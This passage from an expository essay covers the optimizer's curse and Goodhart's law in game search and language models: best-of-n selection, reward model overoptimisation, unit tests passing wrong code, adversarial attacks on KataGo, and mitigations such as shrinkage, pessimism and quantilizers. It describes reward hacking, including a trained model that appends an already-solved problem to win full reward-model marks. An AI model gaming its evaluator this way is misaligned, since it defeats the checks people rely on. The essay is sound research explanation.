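| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |

Going from ten candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles both the error and the true value of the chosen candidate. The error remains half of the score, and the choice keeps getting better. With a perfect evaluator, choosing from 1,000 candidates would give a true value of 3.24, so the errors reduce the possible gain by about 29%. This percentage is the same for any number of candidates.

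Larger errors make searching more candidates less effective, but it still helps. If the errors are three times as spread out as the true values, only a tenth of the winning score comes from true value. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores about 10.2 but has a true value of only 1.02, slightly less than the best of ten had in the table. The best of 10,000 would still have a higher true value than the best of 1,000.

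Someone who knew these distributions could halve every score in the table's example and would no longer be disappointed on average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind, which combines each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. Halving every score does not change which one is highest, so the choice stays the same.

The correction can change which option is chosen if some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 implies an expected true value of 0.3. A score of 1.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 implies 1.2, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing where to get the probabilities.

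### Heavy-tailed errors

In the table, the choice keeps improving because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. The first combination is about 72 billion times as likely as the second.

Now suppose that the errors have a heavy tail, so that an error of 10 is only 16 times less likely than an error of 5. A true value of 5 is still about 270,000 times less likely than a true value of 0. A true value of 0 with an error of 10 is therefore about 17,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 with an error of 5, so a candidate with an extreme score probably has an ordinary true value and a very large error.

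Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They select every candidate whose score is above a threshold and then raise the threshold, which has much the same effect as increasing n. Write V for the true value and X for the error. The average true value of the selected candidates falls back to the average of all candidates under these conditions:

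- V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors add up to a very large number, one of them is almost always responsible. Formally, the probability that their sum exceeds x, divided by the probability that a single error exceeds x, approaches 2 as x grows.
- Extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

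This has been called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. In this case, as optimisation grows without limit, selection does no better than picking a candidate at random.

The same paper proves an opposite result. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and the error has a light enough tail that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. The true value of the selected candidates then grows without limit as optimisation gets stronger. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the effect of optimising too hard depends on the tail of the error. They call the law weak when over-optimising is useless and strong when it is harmful.

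In a game, the true value has an upper limit because nothing is better than a win. Gui, Shao and colleagues analysed best-of-n for this case in *Whether or Where?* (2026). Suppose half the candidates are wins, worth 1, and half are losses, worth 0. If the errors in the score are normally distributed, the highest-scoring candidate is almost certain to be a win once n is large enough, but if they are heavy-tailed, its chance of being a win returns to 50% as n grows.

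Laplace errors fall between the two. Their probability drops by the same factor with each extra unit of error, so beyond some point a higher score gives no more information about the true value. If that factor is e (about 2.7), the chance of a win levels off at e/(1 + e), or 73%.

The decline can appear only after the number of candidates becomes very large. Gui and colleagues simulated up to 512 candidates with errors from Student's t-distribution, which always has a heavy tail but comes closer to the normal distribution as its degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the chosen candidate got better and then worse as the number of candidates grew. With 30, it was still improving at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually decline. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence about what happens with many more candidates.

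### Errors that depend on the true value

Light-tailed errors may not be enough to let true value keep rising without limit if the size of the error depends on how good the candidate is. Kwa and colleagues give an example with normally distributed true values in which candidates between −1 and 1 receive normally distributed errors and the evaluator scores all others exactly. An extreme score then nearly always belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large error. They state that the winner's true value ends up at 0. It should approach 1, because candidates near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but in both cases the true value stays bounded.

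The result is worse when the poorest candidates have the largest errors. Gui and colleagues show that with normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the level with the greatest spread of errors, even if that level is the bottom of the scale. In their simulations, this made best-of-n do worse than a random choice. Ordinary accuracy tests might have given little warning, because the score's rank accuracy (how well it orders candidates) was still 0.83 in one of the failing cases.

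KataGo made errors of this kind against the passing adversary, when it was almost certain of winning games that it was about to lose.

### One disaster in 10,000

A Go program's estimate of its winning chances lies between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense. This limit does little to stop best-of-n from choosing bad positions, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. It will choose a lost position scored 0.99 over a good one scored 0.9.

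Suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a true value of −10 but scores higher than any ordinary candidate. The rest have standard normal true values and errors, as in the earlier example. Best-of-n picks one of the −10 candidates whenever the n candidates include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of picking a disaster | Average true value of the choice |
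|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | −5.32 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | −10.00 |

The average peaks at about 1.70 with roughly 200 candidates, then falls by 1,000 candidates almost to its level with ten. When the choice is random, the disasters lower the average by only 0.001.

Tests on random candidates would probably miss the problem. If one candidate in 10,000 is a disaster, a random sample of 1,000 contains none about 90% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove a related limit for best-of-n. If two evaluators differ only in the true value of their top-scoring fraction δ of candidates, the results of best-of-n differ by at most nδ times the range of true values. If δ is one in 10,000, you can therefore learn little about best-of-100,000 from trying best-of-100.

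Picking at random from the top 1% of scores, instead of always taking the highest, reduces the risk. This is the idea behind quantilizers, and here it would limit the chance of a disaster to 1%.

These figures do not predict how many visits a Go program needs before it makes a mistake. Most visits go to closely related positions that may share an error, so they are not independent draws. Further visits can also correct an error by showing what happens next, which best-of-n never does.

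### An opponent who aims at the error

If one position in 10,000 is disastrous, random sampling needs 10,000 tries on average to find one, while an opponent who already knows where one is needs a single try. If only one in a trillion were disastrous, a program sampling a million positions would almost certainly miss them all, but the informed opponent would find one just as easily.

An opponent can also learn to find blind spots. The cyclic adversary did this by building on the kinds of move that had already worked, at first against weaker networks. The fact that a blind spot rarely comes up in ordinary play therefore gives little protection against a trained opponent. It matters more whether the opponent can reach the blind spot and whether its training gives any indication of how to get there.

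The opponent also has a different aim from the program's own search. The search is meant to find positions with high true value, and it picks up error as a by-product. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the opponent looks for positions that are worth as little as possible to the program but that the program will still enter. An opponent who aims directly at errors finds larger ones. In the normal example with 1,000 candidates, the highest-scoring candidate has an average error of 2.29, while the largest error in the set averages 3.24.

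*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes agents that accidentally encounter another system's overoptimisation failures from agents that deliberately exploit them. Early chess computers faced both kinds of opponent. Some benefited from the horizon effect without intending to, while Friedel provoked it on purpose.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

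Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people rely on them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together. Most of their examples come from outside games, but each form has a counterpart in chess or Go.

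Regressional Goodhart is essentially the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a favourable error. In the rook endgame that Sadikov and colleagues studied, minimax took the lowest of several noisy estimates, which made checkmate look closer than it was. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this form. It is also the mildest, at least with normally distributed errors, because it reduces the gain from optimising but does not turn it into a loss.

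In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to unusual cases where the normal relationship between score and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The score may be too simple, working in typical cases but leaving out something that matters in extreme ones. The horizon effect is an example, since material is a fair guide to most chess positions but not to those where a program has only postponed a loss.

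The relationship between score and goal may also change from one region to another. In Berliner's pawn race, the number of pawns matters much less than which pawn promotes first, so a program that counts material prefers the losing side. A model fitted to data can fail in a similar way where the data are sparse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the optimiser chooses a treatment with a high predicted benefit and a true benefit of zero.

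Causal Goodhart happens when an action raises the score without bringing about the goal. Shannon's formula gives a small bonus for mobility, because well-placed pieces usually have many legal moves. A program could collect this bonus by bringing its queen out early, which adds legal moves but also lets the opponent gain time by attacking the queen. Mobility is correlated with good positions, but increasing it in this way does not make the position good.

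The cyclic attack is an example of adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent with different goals breaks the connection between the score and the goal. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent chooses first, knowing that someone else will then select whatever scores highest. The agent's choices need not be useful in themselves, because they work only through that selection. The adversary's play fits this model well, since its moves lose to a novice but beat KataGo, which chooses its replies using its own mistaken scores.

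Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the agent responds to a reward. They call these cobra effects, after a story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The gift adversary did something similar when it learned in training to stall until its games reached the move limit.

### When more optimisation helps

More optimisation is safe if the errors are independent of the true value and have light enough tails. It may also be safe with heavier tails if the true values vary even more. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), in the cases researchers have studied, optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. In a chess position where one move wins and all the others lose, for example, the true values are so far apart that only a very large error could change the choice.

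Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice for the reward models that score language models' answers. It also fails in Go, because a network trained on self-play makes its errors in particular kinds of position, and some of those positions are lost.

An evaluator that is exact at the end of the game also helps, but only where the search reaches the end. This is one reason why a little search stopped the passing attack but not the cyclic one, where the capture may come more than 100 moves after the adversary starts to surround the ring. A proven win has the highest possible score, so no misjudged position can outrank it. But if a draw scores 0.5 and the evaluator gives a lost position 0.8, the program chooses the lost position over a proven draw.

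An evaluation function whose errors are smaller near good play can help or hurt a stronger search, depending on which positions the search considers. If the policy network keeps the search among sensible moves, a stronger program spends more of its time in positions that the value network evaluates accurately. Self-play strengthens this effect by correcting the errors that the program runs into.

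If the search considers good and bad positions alike, the worst combination is small errors in the good ones and large errors in the bad ones, because the highest scores then tend to come from bad positions, as in the simulations by Gui and colleagues. An opponent can cause this by playing moves that strong players would never choose. The cyclic adversary does so from the opening, and KataGo's sensible replies do not return the game to the kind of position KataGo learned from.

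Extra search in a game gives the program more scores to choose from, which increases the risk of picking an overrated position, but it also checks those scores by looking further ahead. Best-of-n adds more scores without checking them. In ordinary chess the checking evidently mattered more, since Belle gained about 250 rating points from an extra ply. Against the cyclic adversary, KataGo lost most of its games even with ten million visits per move, so most of those visits were probably to positions whose scores had the same error.

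## Does the same happen with language models?

Programs that use language models often generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, so they can select for errors in the score just as a game program does. The effect of more search depends largely on where the score comes from. In several experiments where a neural network scored the outputs, results improved and then got worse as search increased. With exact checkers, such as those for formal proofs, more attempts have continued to improve results.

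### The best-scoring translation is often empty

An early case comes from machine translation. A neural translation program writes one word or word fragment at a time. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and a translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its words. There are too many possible translations to score them all, so programs usually use beam search. It keeps a fixed number (the beam size) of the highest-scoring partial translations, extends each by a word, and again keeps the best.

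Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the translation that a model scored highest of all possible translations. Each additional word lowers the score, so they could discard any partial translation that scored less than a complete one they had already found. This eliminated most possibilities and still gave an exact answer. For 51.8% of the 2,169 sentences in a standard English–German test, the highest-scoring translation was empty.

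| Search | Translation quality (BLEU) | Sentences where the search missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Beam search hid the fault by discarding the empty translation early. Suppose a good translation has 40 words and the model gives each of them a probability of 80%. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores more than seven times higher. But a beam of ten drops the empty translation at the first step if ten possible first words each have a probability above 1 in 1,000. The good translation's score falls below that level only later, so the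 search never compares the two finished translations.

Wider beams keep more of the short translations, and in these tests quality fell as the beam grew. Even search with a beam of 100 missed the top-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences, so only exact search revealed the full extent of the problem.

The model systematically overrates short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, many of the highest-scoring ones were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the log-probability by the translation's length corrected the lengths, but exact search with this correction still did slightly worse than ordinary beam search without it (36.4 against 37.0 BLEU on a subset of sentences). A larger model gave its highest score to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences.

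### Optimising against a reward model

Chatbot developers usually score responses with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Measuring its errors after heavy optimisation would take a large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting these by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised against one of the smaller models and recorded the scores the gold model gave the results.

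For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

- R is the average gold score of the chosen response, counted from the average for a single response.
- d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen responses has moved from the language model's ordinary responses. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.
- α sets how fast the gold score rises at first.
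- β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the data separately for each small reward model.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). The table uses invented values, with α = 1 in both columns.

| Candidates (n) | d | R if β = 0.25 | R if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
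| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

With β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 candidates. Doubling β to 0.5 halves the height of the peak and moves it to about six candidates. The move is this large because d grows slowly with n. With β = 0.5, best-of-n is worse than taking a single response by 1,000 candidates.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A larger language model wrote better responses and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

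If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never fall, as in the best-of-n table in the previous section. Gao and colleagues point out that the decline therefore requires some other kind of error. But their design can't detect errors that the gold and small models share, and people may disagree with both models.

### Best-of-n when the right answer is known

Researchers don't need a gold model when problems have known answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer each question up to 512 times, used a small reward model to choose one response, and checked whether that response's answer was correct.

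| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy fell on all three tests, and on BigBench-Hard almost every chosen answer was wrong by the end. Yu, Wu and Block attribute this to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, some of which get high scores for features such as formatting. Both models in the experiment are small by current standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for better ones.

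Researchers call this inference-time reward hacking. Selection raises the score but lowers the quality the score is meant to measure, without any further training of the language model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n is vulnerable to it when n is large, although a well-chosen n can be optimal under strict conditions on how well the language model covers good responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, considered how often a response wins a head-to-head comparison instead of its average reward, and found that best-of-n was vulnerable to reward hacking on that measure too.

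*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that as the number of candidates grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The paper claims this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses in the bottom half of the scores are good, those from there to the 99th percentile are bad, those above it are good again, and the top 1 in 100,000 are bad. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate is good then falls from 51% with one candidate to 10% with ten, rises to 99% with 1,000, and falls to almost zero with a million.

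The rule does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. This may be common in practice. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts with small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences. In some runs, the true reward rose to a single peak and then fell. In others, the small reward model was so poor that any selection made the result worse.

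The problem also extends beyond text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidate actions grew towards 75, selection increasingly favoured those whose safety and task success had been overestimated.

### Sampling until the tests pass

A program that writes code can use a pass-or-fail check instead of a score. It generates solutions until one passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on example inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. If the tests miss some mistakes, wrong solutions can pass.

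In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this with two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used much more extensive hidden tests to find out which were correct. If 20% of a model's attempts at a task are correct and 5% are wrong but pass the original tests, 80% of accepted solutions are correct, however many attempts the model makes.

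Across many tasks, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises with more attempts, because the model soon solves the easy tasks and wrong solutions are more likely to pass on the rest. Suppose that on half the tasks, each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct and wrong solutions never pass. On the other half, 1% of attempts are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. If the model stops at the first accepted solution for each task, about 5% of accepted solutions are wrong with one attempt per task, and the share approaches 40% as the number of attempts grows.

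| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct solution | Tasks with a wrong solution accepted | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 2.0% | 38.5 |
| 3 | 51.0% | 5.7% | 45.3 |
| 10 | 54.0% | 16.1% | 38.0 |
| 100 | 59.9% | 39.8% | 20.2 |

The share of correct solutions rises until it levels off at 60%. But if a wrong solution is as bad as a correct one is good, the program should stop after three attempts.

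Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. With smaller penalties, the best number varied a lot between models because wrong solutions built up quickly for some and slowly for others. The researchers could not explain this difference.

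Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the tests, so some were less accurate after unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was after one. One wrong solution was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

People wrote the tests in these experiments, but in everyday use a language model often writes them too. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human experts judged 53.6% of such tests to be correct but incomplete. Adding more tests does not necessarily help. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise, with 64 candidate solutions for each task. Using more than five model-written tests barely reduced how often the program chose a wrong candidate over a correct one, because the additional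 tests were based on the same false premise.

### When the checker is exact

A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It may fail to accept a correct proof, for example by running out of time, but as Stroebl and colleagues point out, the model can then generate another. More attempts can therefore only help, though they use more computation.

Researchers measure the potential gain by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that in maths, code and formal proofs, coverage grows roughly as a power law with the number of attempts. An exact checker can identify the correct attempt, so accuracy equals coverage. When Brown and colleagues instead chose by majority vote or with a reward model, accuracy levelled off well below coverage because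 these methods failed to pick some of the correct answers the language model had produced.

An exact check can still test the wrong thing. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of a test suite for programs that rebuild old software. The audit found 28 defects in the checkers. Most rejected correct work, but two let incorrect work through. In one case, a submission could pass every check, including three labelled exact, without containing the numerical solver the task was meant to test. The three strongest models had written real solvers, so their scores did not result from this defect, but those scores were no evidence that the models could write a solver.

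Formal proof has a similar limit. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### Tree search with step-by-step scores

Best-of-n scores only finished responses. A program can also score partial solutions and continue only the promising ones, much as a game program searches a tree of moves. The evaluator in this kind of search is often a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning.

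Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search over reasoning steps with plain repeated sampling. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions it was behind, and by 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points.

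Beam search improved in this comparison, but more slowly than plain sampling. It sometimes got worse when the program generated more candidates at each step but kept the same number. To find out why, Yu, Li and Wang examined failed searches guided by another evaluator, which estimates the chance that a partial solution leads to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of these searches, the language model had produced a usable partial solution at every step, but at some point the evaluator had ranked all the usable ones too low to keep.

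Their measure favours plain sampling because it gives credit if any of the 32 answers is correct, while a program without the answer key would have to choose one. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) instead compared the chosen answers on 23 sets of maths problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and the process reward model released with it.

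| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search produced much more text than best-of-8, but their accuracy was not significantly different. The scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps before it. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions, while the method in the fifth row depends most heavily on the scores of partial ones. This may explain why Monte Carlo tree search did much better than that method.

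A chess search that reaches checkmate no longer needs its evaluation function, but a program that reaches the end of a maths solution still has only the reward model's score to judge it by. Searching deeper may even make the scores less reliable. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, show in theory that partial solutions with no chance of success become more likely to get a misleadingly high score as the reasoning gets longer.

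*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared two ways of scoring solutions in the same beam search, and search clearly helped with one of them. With perplexity, a measure based on the probabilities the language model gives its own text, increasing the beam size from one to four made no difference for one model and lowered the scores of the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points. With a process reward model, the same increase improved all three, by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points, and the weakest model gained the most. A beam of four is small, and Yu, Li and Wang also found their largest advantage at small sizes, so this result does not show that the gains would continue with a wider search.

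### Training against the same scores

Best-of-n can exploit an error in the evaluation function only if the language model happens to produce a response that triggers it. Training the model to raise its score can make such responses common, much as the cyclic adversary learned to steer games towards positions that KataGo misjudged.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes this happening with reward models for maths. When training did not restrict the answer format, the language model learned to attempt the given problem and then add a different, already solved problem. The reward model gave the whole response full marks even though the answer to the given problem was wrong. With two of the reward models, training reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 steps. When part of the reward depended on the average score of the steps in a response, the language model learned to write more steps.

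Gao and colleagues also compared training with best-of-n. Training moved the language model much further from its ordinary responses, as measured by KL divergence, before the gold score peaked. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same score from the small reward model. Training gave lower gold scores than best-of-n at first, but eventually peaked somewhat higher. Training is riskier because it can push the small model's score much higher than best-of-n can.

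## How can a search avoid exploiting its own evaluator?

Quiescence search and adversarial training both improve the scores a program relies on, but neither removes every error. A program can also allow for the remaining errors by correcting the scores before comparing them, avoiding candidates whose scores are uncertain, or settling for less than the highest score. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that we should stop building agents whose aim is to get a high score.

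### Correcting scores before choosing

When the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend turns a score into

m + (s − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

- s is the original score.
- m is the average true value the analyst expects before seeing any scores, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values. Together they make up the prior.
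- σ is the standard deviation of the error in this score.

Suppose a company tests many changes to its website. Based on past tests, it expects the changes' true effects on sales to average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. One test estimates a gain of 0.5%, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.2%. The fraction in the formula is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, so the correction, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces the estimated gain to 0.1%.

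If the prior is right, an option's corrected score is its average true value given everything the analyst has seen. The chosen option is therefore worth its corrected score on average, and no other way of using the same information can do better on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a short proof that choosing by corrected scores is at least as good on average as choosing by the original ones.

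The correction depends heavily on the prior. If the company had assumed a standard deviation of 1% for the true effects instead of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.48%, which is barely a correction. According to the same essay, people's priors are likely to be too wide in general, so some of the bias would remain. A company with many past experiments can estimate the prior from data. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this more flexibly for online experiments by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments.

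Past data are less useful for correcting a score when the search finds something unusual. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, points out that the best-looking actions tend to be unlike those people have data about, so the correction depends most on the prior where there is least evidence for it. For example, when KataGo gives a player a 99% chance of winning in self-play, that player almost always wins. A correction based on self-play would therefore barely change that score, even in positions where the player is about to lose a ring of stones.

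*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) makes a similar distinction. A program that keeps comparing its scores with results will stop making errors that have recurred often, which addresses much of regressional Goodhart, but it learns little about extreme scores that have rarely occurred.

A program can also score each candidate twice, using one set of scores to choose and the other to estimate what the choice is worth. If the errors in the two sets are independent and average zero, the estimate is right on average. This method doesn't need a prior, but each set uses only part of the data, so either the choice or the estimate gets less accurate.

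Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, repeatedly updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value among the next actions. The optimizer's curse therefore inflates the updated value, and later updates build on it. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, trained on different data, and uses one to pick the next action and the other to value it. In his tests, it learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. The method would do little to correct errors in valuing a cyclic group in Go if both value networks had learned from self-play, because their errors would not be independent.

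### Penalising uncertainty

Shrinkage looks for the best average result. A pessimistic program instead asks how bad each candidate could plausibly be and picks the one with the highest lower bound. Suppose L(x) is a lower bound on the true value v(x) of every candidate x. Let c be the candidate with the highest lower bound and b the one with the highest true value. Then

v(b) − v(c) ≤ v(b) − L(c) ≤ v(b) − L(b)

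The first step holds because c is worth at least L(c), and the second because no candidate has a higher lower bound than c. The program therefore loses at most the gap between the best candidate's true value and that candidate's lower bound. This limit holds however badly the evaluator overrates the other candidates, as long as their lower bounds are valid.

The cost is that the program passes over good candidates when it knows little about them. It also needs a lower bound from somewhere, and a common way to get one is to train several evaluators, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Suppose five value networks give these chances of winning:

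| Move | Scores from the five networks | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.40, 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.75, 0.72, 0.76, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

A program that averages the scores plays A, while one that uses the lowest score plays B. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation, which the program could have used to search further ahead.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) argues for using the most pessimistic member of a committee of theories, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. If the correct theory is in the minority, the average prediction can be far too low, but the highest is at least as high as the correct one. This works only if the committee contains the correct theory. A single theory that greatly overestimates harm can also block every useful action.

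Demski's objection to averaging applies here too. A weighted average of several flawed scores is also flawed, and a search can choose an option that is disastrous under one score for a moderate gain under the rest. The correct score is guaranteed to affect the choice only if it has more than half of the weight. A commenter on the essay replied that this worst case depends on how value changes as resources run out. If losing any important feature sharply reduces value, and the combined score reflects this, the score will favor options that preserve all of them.

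Monte Carlo tree search can get a lower bound on each move's value from its own visits. Suppose the scores in the tree below each move have a standard deviation of 0.2. A move that averages 0.60 over 25 visits has a standard error of 0.04, and one that averages 0.58 over 400 visits has a standard error of 0.01. Subtracting two standard errors from each average gives 0.52 for the first move and 0.56 for the second, so a cautious program plays the second.

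During the search, the visit formula does the opposite, adding a bonus for moves with few visits. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay, thinks both are right at different stages. The program should thoroughly check whether the apparent best move is really that good, then penalise any remaining uncertainty when it chooses.

Visits only measure scatter in the scores, however, so after many visits to the same blind spot the penalty almost disappears.

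The theory for best-of-n supports pessimism. Huang and colleagues designed a pessimistic version and proved that, with suitable settings, its results do not get worse as n grows. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary and pessimistic selection in a simplified model, where a response's true reward is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, and derived bounds that favour pessimism. Even a perfect selector gains slowly in this model, because the best of n responses is on average at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 100 responses to 10,000 raises this limit only from 3.0 to 4.3. The model is far simpler than a real reward model and can't show how well an ensemble detects a real blind spot.

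An ensemble fails to detect a blind spot that all its members share. Members trained on the same data are likely to share blind spots, because the same kinds of position were missing from their training. Networks developed separately may share them too. Cyclic attacks also work on several Go programs besides KataGo, so the value networks of all these programs might rate a doomed ring as safe. Their evaluations would probably differ more on the original adversary's games, since it did much worse against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo than against KataGo.

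### Optimising less

A quantilizer limits how strongly a program selects for a high score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, who presented the work at a workshop in 2016. The announcement gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one at random according to the original probabilities. Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

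If one action in 10,000 is a disaster and q is 1%, the chance of a disaster is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. The bound holds even if the score is completely wrong about which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* describes the attraction as trusting a class of actions without trusting any individual action in it.

The table returns to the earlier example, in which one candidate in 10,000 is worth −10 but outscores all the ordinary ones.

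| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.77 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.16 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −10.00 |

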